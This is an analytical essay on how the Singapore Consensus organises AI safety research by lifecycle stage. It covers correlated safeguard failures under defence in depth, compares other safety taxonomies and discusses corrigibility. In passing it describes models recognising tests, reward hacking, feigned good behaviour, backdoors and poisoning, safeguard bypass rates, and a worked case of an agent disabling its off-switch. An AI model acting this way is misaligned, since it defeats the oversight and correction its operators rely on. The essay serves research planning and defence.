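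A defender of the scheme could reply that every document has to put each topic somewhere, and that cross-references can link it to the other relevant chapters. This is reasonable, because repeating every topic in every relevant chapter would make an agenda unreadable. Whether the defence succeeds depends on what the cross-references contain. The table counts the passages in the 2026 edition that deal with each problem and direct readers to a numbered section. Each domain in the edition's note for policymakers counts as one passage.

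| Problem | Passages with a section number | Sections they point to | Interaction they describe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation awareness | 3 | Mainly 1.1 and 1.5 | Awareness makes tests less trustworthy; nothing on training |
| Written reasoning | 2 | 3.1 and 3.2 | None, although Section 3.1 itself warns about training |
| Reward hacking | 1 | 1.1, 1.5, 3.1 and 3.2 | Loopholes undermine tests; nothing on specification |
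| Open-weight models | About 13 | Mainly 2.2.5 and Chapter 4 | Weak prevention increases the need for resilience |

The defence works for open-weight models because several of the passages explain why prevention and resilience depend on each other, and a reader who starts in almost any chapter will find Section 2.2.5.

It works much less well for the other problems. None of their cross-references leads to the chapter on development, the stage when evaluation awareness and reward hacking begin and when developers decide whether to train on written reasoning. The first three rows all include the same paragraph from the start of the control chapter. That paragraph is the edition's best attempt to address these problems together, since it names loopholes and evaluation awareness as difficulties for testing and lists readable reasoning among the research priorities. But it treats the behaviour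 as something evaluators and monitors have to cope with, and leaves out the training that might prevent it.

The note for policymakers also separates two related problems. Under loss of control, it lists tests that still work when a model recognises them and, a few lines later, recommends reasoning that people can read and monitor. It doesn't mention that readable reasoning is one of the main ways to find out whether a model has recognised a test.

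In the 2025 edition, Tegmark and colleagues ended their paragraph on written reasoning with a useful pointer to the section on specification, which described a case where training on a model's reasoning had backfired. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues moved the paragraph to the section on control and dropped both the pointer and the description of what happened in training. They kept the general warning, so the omission was probably an editing accident.

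The gaps would be easy to fill. A document organized by stage can give a particular problem its own section and link it to the other chapters, as the section on open-weight models shows. A similar section on how training affects tests and monitors, placed under development with references to Sections 1.1 and 3.1, would cover most of what the other three problems have in common.

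## Do the stages add up to defence in depth?

Both editions of the Singapore Consensus adopt a "defence-in-depth model", which means using several safeguards so that one can stop what another misses. Tegmark and colleagues use the term to introduce their division into assessment, development and control. This suggests that work in all three areas would provide several layers of protection, which is only partly true because the protection depends on how often the safeguards fail together. Knowing the stage at which someone applies each safeguard is little help in predicting this.

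### Reactors, aircraft and Swiss cheese

Nuclear engineers began by putting several physical barriers between radioactive material and the outside world, and later added ways to protect the barriers. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes the resulting system, which has five levels. Good design and construction should prevent faults. If a fault occurs anyway, control systems detect and correct it. If the control systems fail, safety systems keep the fuel cool and the radioactive material inside. If those fail too, the staff try to limit the damage. If a lot of radioactive material still escapes, emergency services protect the people nearby.

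The advisers call the independence of the levels "a key element", because without it the failure of one level could cause the next to fail. Engineers have to build it in deliberately, for example by keeping duplicate safety systems physically apart so that one fire can't destroy both. A flood or an earthquake can still disable several levels at once, as a tsunami did at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. According to the IAEA's *Learning from Fukushima Daiichi*, the tsunami flooded the emergency diesel generators and some of the backup batteries, and the cores of three reactors melted. In the IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024), the advisers still considered the concept valid but wanted more independence and diversity in how plants apply it.

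James Reason, a British psychologist who studied human error, pictured a similar idea as slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a safeguard, each hole is a weakness, and an accident happens when the holes line up. The picture became popular in aviation, where a mid-air collision usually requires air traffic controllers, pilots and the aircraft's warning systems to fail on the same occasion. Reason also pointed out that some holes come from conditions such as understaffing or poor design, which can go unnoticed for years. One such condition can open holes in several slices.

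The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* applies the Swiss cheese diagram to AI. Its four slices are, in order, training that limits undesired behaviour, filters and similar safeguards in the product, monitoring after deployment, and societal resilience. It acknowledges that every current technique is flawed, but argues that layering them can offer much stronger protection. In the 2026 Report, Bengio and colleagues call defence in depth "a core principle in risk management".

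### How much a common cause matters

The argument for layering safeguards by stage is short:

- Every safeguard fails sometimes.
- Safeguards at different stages fail for different reasons.
- Therefore they rarely all fail together.

Hardly anyone disputes that every safeguard fails sometimes. The update reports that sophisticated attackers who get ten attempts still bypass safeguards about half the time. The claim that safeguards fail for different reasons is much less certain, and the case for defence in depth depends heavily on it.

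Suppose three safeguards each fail to stop 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, all three fail in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of cases. Now suppose that some failures have a common cause, which defeats all three safeguards at once. Reliability engineers call the share of such failures the beta factor. If p is the failure rate of each safeguard and b is the beta factor, the joint failure rate is roughly

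bp + ((1 − b)p)³

The first term covers common causes, and the second covers separate failures that coincide. With p = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the terms are 2% and about 0.05%, so all three safeguards fail in about 2.05% of cases, about twenty times as often as if they were independent. The table gives the result for other values of b and for a fourth safeguard with the same failure rate.

| Share of failures with a common cause (b) | All three safeguards fail | All four safeguards fail |
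| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 0.59% | 0.51% |
| 10% | 1.07% | 1.01% |
| 20% | 2.05% | 2.00% |
| 50% | 5.01% | 5.00% |

These numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real AI system, but they show why adding safeguards can be a poor use of effort. When b is 20%, a fourth safeguard barely changes the joint failure rate, while halving b cuts it almost in half.

*Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), a paper on reliability mathematics, gives a typical b of 1% to 10% for well-designed industrial equipment and labels 20% "poorly separated". b is higher when components share their environment, design or maintenance. A chatbot's safeguards usually share at least a developer, and often the people who decided what counts as dangerous.

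### Do AI safeguards share failure modes?

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe, including reinforcement learning from human feedback and Bengio's Scientist AI. They listed seven failure modes, which are conditions under which a safeguard has a real chance of failing, and argued which ones applied to each technique. The counts below come from their summary of the results.

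| Failure mode | Techniques exposed | Unclear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers won't accept the cost of safety, including weaker performance | 2 | 1 |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | 4 | 1 |
| Models learn early in training to feign good behaviour | 4 | 0 |
| AI systems collude with one another | 3 | 1 |
| Training on one bad task, such as writing insecure code, causes misbehaviour in general | 4 | 0 |
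| Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it | 4 | 0 |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | 6 | 0 |

The techniques that are cheapest for companies to adopt also have the most failure modes in common. Learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and weak-to-strong generalisation (training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's judgements) share five of the seven failure modes, so a company that used all three would still be exposed to those five. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate between AI systems with representation engineering, which alters how a model internally represents concepts such as honesty. These two techniques have mostly different weaknesses, but both fail if good behaviour doesn't carry over to new situations.

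Dung and Mai reached these results by argument rather than experiment, and they call their analysis exploratory. Some of their judgements are debatable. For example, their table lists iterated amplification, in which people break hard tasks into parts for AI systems, as prone to neither deception nor collusion, but their text suggests it may be prone to both. They considered only training and design methods, leaving out monitoring and safety tests. They think these would be promising additional layers because they work so differently from the methods compared, but the comparison can't show whether a training method and a monitor would fail together.

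Experience with ordinary software gives some reason for doubt. In the 1980s John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested programs that different people had independently written to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes this experiment and a recent one with twelve AI models and 224 programming problems. Combining five of the models' programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their failures had been independent.

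In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured the overlap between safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before it carries them out. The test set contained 560 actions that the safeguards should have stopped. One safeguard was a list of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in an action's text, and the others were language models acting as judges.

Two judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions, and both missed the same 5.2%, nearly five times the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. In the beta-factor model, that corresponds to a b of about 46%. Pairing a judge with the rules worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4% of the actions, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and a judge, close to the 1.4% expected under independence.

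Yang does not claim that the rules and the judges are independent. Nobody in the test was trying to get past both, and on a harder set of cases from another source, the pairs were about midway between independence and complete overlap. Some actions may also be hard for every safeguard to recognise, which makes failures coincide even without a shared design flaw. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found a similar pattern with adaptive attackers. Seven stacked safeguards did not fail independently, but much of the overlap reflected how easy it was to get each harmful request answered.

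Yang's rules and judges all do the same job just before an agent acts, and they belong to the same area under the Consensus's definitions. Yet one combination gave nearly independent protection and the other didn't, so the way a safeguard works seems to matter more than its stage. Safeguards at different stages can also share weaknesses. For example, a company might use one language model to rate a chatbot's answers during training and later use the same model to filter them after release. If that model doesn't recognise a dangerous request, both the training and the filter are likely to miss it.

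People can cause the same problem. Suppose a company's experts overlook one route to a biological weapon. The relevant papers stay in the training data, the refusal training doesn't cover it, the filter lets questions about it through, and the monitoring staff don't know what to look for. The company has four safeguards in two areas, but all four miss the same route.

### Why an area is not a layer

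Even if every safeguard failed independently, the areas of the Consensus would not be layers of defence, because a layer has to stop something. Refusal training stops some harmful answers and a filter stops others, but a test only measures how well they do it. The Swiss cheese diagram in *International AI Safety Report 2025* has no slice for risk assessment. The IAEA's five levels don't include it either, because nuclear engineers use safety assessment to show that the levels work.

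A company that finds its model too dangerous can hold it back, which adds a layer of defence. But that decision is only as reliable as the test behind it, and the company relies on the same tests to choose training methods and plan its monitoring. Tegmark and colleagues write that "consequential development and deployment decisions are predicated on these assessments". If a test is invalid, perhaps because the model recognised that it was being tested, all of these decisions can be wrong at once.

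A bad test also distorts the estimated failure rate of combined safeguards more than that of any single safeguard. Suppose three independent safeguards each fail 1% of the time in testing, when the true rate is 10%. The developer would expect all three to fail in one attack out of a million, when the true rate is one in a thousand, so a tenfold error about each safeguard becomes a thousandfold error about the combination. Testing can itself cause harm, as it did when agents under evaluation attacked Hugging Face.

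The other areas don't correspond neatly to layers either. Control contains several layers, including filters, user monitoring and off-switches. The cheese diagram puts watermarks in the slice for monitoring after deployment, but the 2026 Consensus puts them under societal resilience.

A funder who gives one grant to each research area could end up with safeguards that all miss the same attacks, even though two grants within control could have paid for safeguards that cover each other's gaps. Funders who want defence in depth should ask applicants which failures of existing safeguards their new one would catch, because how well it performs on its own is a poor guide to what it would add. Yang found that adding a set of rules to the rule list cut its share of missed dangerous actions by a fifth, but the added rules caught nothing that had got past any combination of three judges.

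### Raising costs and buying time

Someone who accepts all of this can still reasonably recommend layering. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that correlation shrinks the benefit of a second safeguard "without removing it", because the second one helps whenever it stops anything the first lets through. In the illustrative example, the joint failure rate of 2.05% is far higher than 0.1%, but it is about a fifth of the 10% rate for a single safeguard.

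If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, an attacker needs 7 attempts for an even chance of beating the single safeguard, 34 for three safeguards with b at 20%, and 693 for three independent safeguards. Each failed attempt takes effort and gives the developer another chance to notice the attacker and suspend the account.

Nuclear safety also relies on time. The IAEA's advisers note that in most severe accidents, a substantial period passes between the first fault and the point when core damage becomes unavoidable. Trained staff can intervene during that period, but only if they have prepared for it. The advisers also insist that having several levels of defence does not justify running a reactor with one missing. A developer who followed the same rule would take a chatbot offline if its monitoring broke down, even if the filter still worked.

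The calculation of attempts overstates the defender's chances, though. An attacker who finds a weakness common to all the safeguards can use it again and publish it for others. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can practise attacks without the developer seeing the failures. The cost of getting past safeguards may also be falling relative to the cost of building them, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025*. One reason is that as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data can make a model misbehave in response to particular prompts.

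Adding safeguards also increases false refusals, since any one of them can block a legitimate request. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested safeguards individually and expected a combined false-refusal rate of 60%, but the rate was 83% when they ran them together. Such tests deliberately include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals.

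## What does sorting by stage bring forward, compared with other ways of sorting?

Sorting by lifecycle stage makes tests, outside audits and monitoring easy to find in the Singapore Consensus, but it leaves less room for theoretical problems such as corrigibility, which is whether a system accepts correction and shutdown. The stage at which a safeguard applies is also a poor guide to why it fails, and two safeguards protect best when they fail for different reasons. Researchers had sorted AI safety by the cause of failure, and by several other principles, years before the Singapore Consensus. The 2025 edition lists some of these frameworks as sources, including a cycle of training and checking, a catalogue of obstacles and a grid for governance research, but it takes its structure from the International AI Safety Report.

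### Sorting by the source of the fault

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) looked for problems that researchers could start experimenting on at once, without first settling arguments about superintelligence. They considered only accidents, meaning unintended harm, and sorted them by "where in the process things went wrong". In this process, a designer chooses an objective, judges how well the system meets it, and lets the system learn. They illustrated each of their five problems with an office cleaning robot.

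| Source of the fault | Problem | What the robot might do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The objective is wrong | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way |
| The objective is wrong | Reward hacking | Cover a mess with something it can't see through |
| Checking the objective often is too expensive | Scalable oversight | Throw out a stray phone along with the sweet wrappers |
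| The system learns badly from its data or experience | Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| The system learns badly from its data or experience | Distributional shift | Use its office methods on a factory floor |

The rows look a little like lifecycle stages, but a fault can arise long before someone deals with it. Reward hacking begins with a badly chosen objective, though the developer may notice it in a test or only after months of use. Amodei and colleagues discuss all of that under reward hacking. Sorting by stage requires asking when each piece of the work happens.

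Sorting by fault also gives side effects their own heading, which the problem warrants. A designer can penalise the robot for breaking vases, but she can't list everything else it might break. Amodei and colleagues therefore consider a general penalty on change. The simplest version measures the distance d(s_i, s_0) between the present state of the world, s_i, and the starting state, s_0. A robot with that penalty would resist every change, including changes other people make. A better version compares the present state with the state that would have followed if the robot had done nothing. But doing nothing can be destructive too, as when a robot stops moving its arms while carrying a heavy box.

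Another idea is to penalise the robot's influence over its surroundings, using a measure from information theory called empowerment. The obvious formula fails here too. A button that cuts the electricity to a million houses counts as only one bit of empowerment, because the robot can either press it or not. The 2025 Consensus treats side effects as something a good specification should avoid, but has no heading for research on how to define them.

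The main limitation of the 2016 scheme is that it covers only problems caused by designers' mistakes. It leaves out deliberate misuse, such as someone downloading a model and using it to write malware.

### Sorting by the property a system should have

Researchers at DeepMind soon found a sharper way to tell some of these problems apart. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes a set of small test worlds in which a learning agent moves around a grid to earn reward. Each world also has a performance function, hidden from the agent, which measures what the designers want. If the reward and the performance function differ, the world poses a specification problem. If they are the same but the agent may still fail, for example because the test grid differs from the training grid, it poses a robustness problem. The researchers tried two standard learning algorithms. With some tuning, both learned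 to earn the visible reward quite well, but they failed on the specification problems, as expected, because neither had any mechanism for dealing with a wrong reward.

One of these worlds is a simple model of evaluation awareness. The agent can take a shortcut, but it loses points for this only when a supervisor is present. The designers want it never to take the shortcut, but an agent that maximises its reward will learn to take it when the supervisor is away. The researchers class this as a specification problem. On that view, the training rewards the wrong behaviour, and a more realistic test would reveal the behaviour but not fix it.

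*Building safe artificial intelligence* (2018), by Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at DeepMind, extended the scheme by adding assurance, the ability to monitor and control a system while it runs. Much of this vocabulary reappears in the Singapore Consensus, but specification, robustness and assurance are properties a system should have throughout its life, rather than stages completed in order.

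*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divides machine learning (ML) safety research into four problems. Robustness research helps systems withstand unusual events and attacks. Monitoring research finds hazards, and alignment research steers systems towards goals that are hard to specify. Systemic safety research uses ML to make a system's surroundings safer, for example by patching insecure software or helping institutions forecast events. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes this view of safety as wider than that of Amodei and colleagues, because it includes monitoring and the context around a system. The 2021 paper also anticipated much of what the 2026 Consensus calls societal resilience.

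Hendrycks and colleagues treat monitoring as a kind of work that can happen at any stage. It includes the search for backdoors, which are hidden flaws that an attacker plants during training. For example, a face recognition system that guards a building might work perfectly until someone wears a particular piece of jewellery, and then let that person in. Engineers can look for such a flaw before or after they install the system. Under the Consensus's definitions, the same search would be verification before installation and control afterwards.

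Hendrycks and colleagues link the parts of their scheme when they discuss proxy gaming, which is close to reward hacking. Suppose a company trains one neural network to score another's answers. The second network can raise its score by finding answers that the first overrates, much as an attacker looks for inputs that fool a model. The paper therefore refers readers to its section on adversarial robustness for scorers that are harder to fool, and to its section on monitoring for detectors that could catch a model deceiving people to win their approval. A reader who starts from the problem can thus find remedies in three parts of the paper.

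### Cycles, obstacles and grids

*AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) surveys methods for making AI systems behave as people intend. It distinguishes forward alignment, which trains a system to behave well, from backward alignment, which gathers evidence about whether the training worked and governs the system accordingly. The two form a cycle, because people use what they learn from checking one system to set the requirements for training the next. The survey also lists four objectives: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. Each of its four research areas (learning from feedback, learning under distribution shift, assurance and governance) usually serves several of these objectives, so a reader can look up work by either its kind or its purpose.

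*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) replaces the cycle with a timeline. Forward alignment happens during training and before deployment, while backward alignment changes a trained model during or after deployment. The paper acknowledges that Ji and colleagues drew the line less strictly. It also distinguishes empirical alignment, which fits a system to observed human behaviour, from prescriptive alignment, which gives it explicit rules. Together the two distinctions give four combinations. For example, old expert systems with hand-written rules are forward and prescriptive, while fine-tuning a released model on new data is backward and empirical. The paper finds that most recent research is empirical and warns that this can import statistical biases. Biased data about human behaviour can do damage before or after release, so this argument depends more on where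 a system's values come from than on when it is aligned.

People who classify safety research seem strongly drawn to ordering it by time. The Singapore Consensus turned the 2015 headings, which began as kinds of failure, into phases of work.

Usman Anwar and colleagues sorted by obstacle in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), which describes 18 challenges in three groups: gaps in scientific understanding, weaknesses in the methods for developing and deploying models, and sociotechnical problems such as misuse and poor governance. An obstacle can affect several stages but needs only one entry under this scheme. For example, if researchers can't interpret what happens inside a model, they have trouble training, testing and monitoring it.

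*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), by Anka Reuel, Ben Bucknall and colleagues, covers the technical tools that governments and other overseers need. It sorts research in a grid that sets capacities, such as assessment, access, verification and security, against four targets: data, computing power, models and deployment. One cell covers verifying how someone uses computing power, such as by checking that a data centre runs only the jobs its owner has declared. Deployment is one of the four targets rather than a stage that separates chapters.

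### Five problems in each scheme

The table shows where each scheme puts five problems. "Whole" means one heading covers the problem's cause, tests for it and possible remedies, or explicitly links to them. Some placements are judgement calls because the older texts use different names. The table omits the 2025 map of forward and backward alignment because it sorts methods, and most of these problems would fit in several of its squares.

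| Scheme | Evaluation awareness | Reward hacking | Open-weight misuse | Jailbreaks | Corrigibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei and colleagues, by source of fault | No heading | Own heading (whole) | Out of scope | Out of scope | Brief mention under side effects |
| *AI Safety Gridworlds* and Ortega and Maini, by property | Specification, in 2017 only | Specification (whole) | No heading | Robustness (whole) | Specification in 2017, assurance in 2018 |
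| Hendrycks and colleagues, by property | Monitoring (whole) | Alignment, with links (whole) | Partly monitoring and systemic safety | Robustness (whole) | Brief mention under alignment |
| Ji and colleagues, by cycle | Causes of misalignment; assurance | Causes of misalignment; learning from feedback | Governance | Distribution shift; assurance | An objective, controllability |
| Anwar and colleagues, by obstacle | Methods, as unreliable evaluation | No single heading | Sociotechnical problems | Methods (whole) | No heading |
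| Reuel and colleagues, by grid | Assessment | No heading | Security; ecosystem monitoring | Security | No heading |
| Singapore Consensus 2025, by stage | Control, in a clause | Development, with a link to control | Development; control | Development (whole) | Control |
| Singapore Consensus 2026, by stage | Risk assessment; control | Development; control | Development; resilience, with links (whole) | Development (whole) | No heading |

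Research on jailbreaks tends to stay together under almost any way of sorting, because the attack, the test and the training all use the same prompts.

Hendrycks and colleagues give evaluation awareness the fullest treatment, though they wrote before chatbots made it a practical concern. They cite digital organisms that evolved to "play dead" when a researcher was monitoring them and behaved differently afterwards, and Volkswagen cars built to cheat emissions tests. A capable model trained to win human approval might similarly gain by deceiving its monitors. In the same section, they propose planting hidden functions in models to test whether detectors can find them, and developing training methods that keep models from acquiring the unwanted behaviour. The 2025 Consensus has only a clause on the subject, in a passage on the theory of idealised agents, where Song and colleagues note that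 a system may act differently if it infers that it is in a simulation.

Open-weight misuse is the case where sorting by stage has a real advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues expected operators to detect malicious users with anomaly detectors, but these work only while somebody operates the model. Publishing the weights happens at a specific time, so a scheme built around deployment makes it easy to see which safeguards the developer gives up by doing so.

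Sorting by cause is difficult in practice because someone has to diagnose the cause first. Ji and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that is trained to be helpful, honest and harmless but still gives a detailed harmful answer. If the people who rated answers during training would have marked this one down, the model has learned the wrong goal from a sound reward, which is goal misgeneralisation. If they had an incentive to give high marks to anything that looked helpful, the model has earned its reward in a way nobody wanted, which is reward hacking. The answer is the same in both cases, but a safety team can usually tell whether it found the answer before or after release, even if it can't tell why the model gave it.

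### What becomes easier to find

Assessment makes up a third of the scheme in the 2025 Consensus, and it includes a section on the infrastructure that outside auditors need. Amodei and colleagues have no heading for testing a finished system or for testing by outsiders. Hendrycks and colleagues, despite their wide view of safety, give auditing only a sentence, as something that could later become part of systemic safety.

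The difference comes largely from who each text is written for. A machine learning researcher looking for a problem to work on needs to know what goes wrong and whether anyone can experiment on it, while an official wants to know who should do what, and when. Sorting by stage suits the official because different people often take over at each stage. An engineer hands a model to evaluators, the evaluators report to a manager who decides whether to release it, and an operations team runs it after release. When a document sorts research in the same order, each of these people can find the part that concerns them, though in practice the sequence is rarely so tidy.

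Sorting by stage may be most useful for showing when managers have to make a decision. Before a release, for example, a company has to decide whether to go ahead, so someone can ask whether the model has crossed a risk threshold and hold a named person responsible for the answer. A property such as robustness comes in degrees and doesn't indicate when the company has to decide.

Thinking about the period after release also brings up practical work that the other schemes mostly leave out, and that a theorist listing the ways an agent can go wrong would probably miss. Song and colleagues want infrastructure that logs what AI agents do, so that investigators can reconstruct an accident. They ask how an operator could isolate a compromised part of a system without stopping critical functions, and how well emergency procedures would withstand human error or a system that tried to exploit them.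 They also call for research on whether companies' risk management frameworks work, which is hard to study from outside because companies disclose so little about them.

Monitoring does less to distinguish sorting by stage from other schemes, because Ortega and Maini included it in 2018 and Hendrycks and colleagues made it one of the four parts of their scheme. Hendrycks and colleagues also discuss how staff stop paying attention to a detector that raises too many false alarms, a problem that applies to any safeguard that depends on people.

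### Corrigibility, a problem without a stage

It is surprisingly hard to give an AI system a reason to leave its off-switch alone, though adding the switch is easy. Suppose a system earns 100 points for finishing a task, and there is a 10% chance that its operators will shut it down first. Its expected score is 90 points if it leaves the switch alone and 100 if it disables it. A system that maximises its expected score will therefore disable the switch whenever doing so reduces its score by less than 10 points.

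The designers could remove the incentive by awarding 100 points for being shut down. The system can then expect 100 points either way, so it gains nothing by disabling the switch. But it also gains nothing by keeping the switch working, or by building the switch into any new system it helps create. And if the designers set the award slightly too high, the system will score higher by provoking its operators into shutting it down. Nate Soares and colleagues worked through such problems in *Corrigibility* (2015) and found no proposal that did everything they wanted.

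Another approach is to leave the system uncertain about what people want. If it treats a human's attempt to switch it off as evidence that it is doing something wrong, it may have a reason to allow the shutdown. Amodei and colleagues mention this idea while discussing side effects, call shutdown an interesting problem in its own right, and say that practical systems of this sort are still a long way off. Ortega and Maini point out that frequent interruptions also change the task that a learning system experiences, so it may draw the wrong lessons from them.

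Shutdown resistance involves every stage, so no single stage fully covers it. The incentive to resist comes from the system's objective, which designers choose during development. Experiments on whether a model resists shutdown belong to risk assessment, and the shutdown switch belongs to control. If the system then helps to build its successor, the designers return to development and have to ask whether the successor will accept correction too. Song and colleagues also raise this last question in theoretical terms, asking whether a system that can modify itself will keep its goals and whether anyone can predict what it will do.

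The Singapore Consensus puts corrigibility research in a paragraph under control, between research on overseeing very capable systems and research on containing them. This placement makes sense if corrigibility means operators pressing a button. It makes less sense for the theory, because developers would need most of it finished before building the system. The 2026 edition no longer has the heading.

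Schemes based on properties don't settle where interruptibility belongs either. DeepMind's researchers treated it as a specification problem in 2017, and a year later Ortega and Maini moved it to assurance. Ji and colleagues have the best solution, since controllability is one of their four objectives and any of their research areas can contribute to it. A theorist who works on corrigibility would find her goal among those objectives, though no research area is devoted to it.

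The Consensus is meant to show where research is lacking, so the small number of people working on this theory is a weak reason for giving it less space. It would be a good reason in a survey of the same length, because about thirty pages isn't enough to give every small field a section.

### Links between stages, and whether to build at all

The cycle described by Ji and colleagues includes a link from checking a system back to training it. The Consensus makes this link only through cross-references, so someone studying how a company should use monitoring data to write its next specification would have to gather the material from several chapters.

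The Singapore Consensus opens the three parts of its development chapter with questions: "How do we want the system to behave?", "How do we build the system?" and "Does the system meet its specification?" It leaves out whether anyone should build the system, partly because it excludes policy research and a decision to forgo a technology is largely political. But that decision also depends on technical questions, such as how well researchers can predict a model's dangerous capabilities before training it and whether a less capable system could do the same job. The Consensus covers research on the first under risk assessment and on the second under development, but presents neither as a way to decide whether to go ahead.

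A lifecycle makes this omission easy because it begins with somebody making a system. The assessments in the Consensus can lead a company to change a model or hold it back, so the question does come up, but by then the company may have spent heavily on the model and have strong reasons to release it.

The older technical schemes also leave out the question of whether a system is too dangerous to start building. Amodei and colleagues say that AI is likely to be overwhelmingly beneficial and then concentrate on making it safe. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how competition can push companies into shortcuts, using the example of Boeing's 737 MAX, which crashed twice in five months, killing 346 people. They propose developing safety methods early enough that using them is cheap. That might well reduce the pressure, but it wouldn't help a company decide against building a particular system.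 The schemes that include governance have an obvious place for that decision, which is an argument for reading one of them alongside the Consensus.

### Counting risks and papers by stage

The best-known count of AI risks by stage comes from the AI Risk Repository, a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Peter Slattery and colleagues (2024) collected 777 risks from 43 published frameworks and recorded when each was expected to arise. They coded 65% as arising after deployment and 10% before it. The frameworks were unclear about the timing of most of the others.

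The coding records when a risk appears, but the best time to prevent it may be much earlier, so a funder would be mistaken to conclude that most of the money should go to research on deployed systems. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a report for the US Department of Defense, which estimates that about 75% of the decisions that matter most for a system's safety fall early in development. The estimate comes from conventional engineering, so the exact figure may not apply to AI. It is compatible with the coding because an early decision, such as a badly chosen training objective, can produce flattery that reaches users after release.

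The count also depends on which risks the 43 frameworks describe. If several of them mention deepfakes, deepfakes can enter the database several times, and a risk that none of them mentions is missing, however serious. Internal deployment is also hard to classify, because a harm inside the developer's own offices could count as arising before or after deployment.

Counts of research papers can mislead in a similar way. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams examined several dozen safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted the papers by approach and found three approaches that had few or no papers and that companies had little incentive to take up: model organisms (models built with a known flaw), safety when several AI systems interact, and safety by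 design.

All three neglected approaches fall under development in the scheme of Song and colleagues, who cite this survey. So does much of the research that companies already publish in quantity, including work on human feedback and interpreting models. A count by area would therefore have made development look well supplied with research, and a funder relying on it would have missed the gaps that Delaney and colleagues found by sorting the same papers into finer categories.

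## Do these documents set priorities, and has anyone acted on them?

Both editions of the Singapore Consensus leave out some topics and call the rest priorities, but neither ranks them. A funder with money for five projects still has to decide which five matter most, and knowing that one belongs to development and another to control helps only a little. Singapore's leaders have since cited the Consensus in public, but it is much harder to show that it has changed what anyone studies.

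### How the planners wrote the text

Song and colleagues started from the January 2025 International AI Safety Report and 13 other agendas and frameworks. Some came from companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI), some from government bodies (the UK's AI Security Institute and NIST, the US standards agency), and most of the rest from academics. Participants commented on the planning committee's draft in writing and in person. The writers revised it over several rounds, aiming for "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers".

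Comments on a draft are a good way to learn what people object to, but a poor way to learn what they would put first. Participants will probably object to a topic they consider a waste of time, but the draft doesn't rank topics, so someone who considers one the tenth most important of forty has nothing to correct. Song and colleagues report no vote, scores or budget, and they don't explain how they settled disagreements. They list everyone who took part, so being listed shows that someone had the chance to comment, not that he or she would fund every topic.

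For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues repeated the procedure, starting from the 2025 text, and came closer to setting priorities. Their executive summary singles out three subjects as critical after the events of the past year: growing misuse, the safety of open-weight models, and AI systems that can undermine tests and oversight. But for misuse alone, it refers readers to the entire chapters on development, control and societal resilience, so a funder who treated all of that as urgent would have ruled out very little.

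In their conclusion, Bengio and colleagues report a high level of agreement on priorities but acknowledge that not all contributors agree on how to prioritise the objectives. Both statements can be true if the contributors agreed on what belongs on the list but not on its order. However, the note for policymakers calls the agenda "prioritised" and introduces its topics as those that experts judge most urgent, which is odd because Bengio and colleagues describe no poll of experts.

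### A survey that does rank

In the month the first edition came out, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, published a ranking of the kind it lacks. The lead author works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The survey ran from December 2024 to March 2025, before the Singapore meeting, and covered 105 areas of technical research in 20 categories. Respondents chose the categories they knew and rated areas within them from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) on two statements:

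- Importance: solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- Tractability: an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. They ranked only the 76 areas with at least three ratings on each statement. The table lists the top five, the bottom three and two from the middle.

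| Rank | Research area | Importance (ratings) | Tractability (ratings) | Promise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Forecasting what models can do as they grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests of how well models deceive, scheme, persuade and understand their own situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
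| 4 | Tools for tracking what AI agents do | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Tests of cyberattack ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 44 | Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |
| 45 | Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 3.92 (12) | 3.33 (12) | 13.06 |
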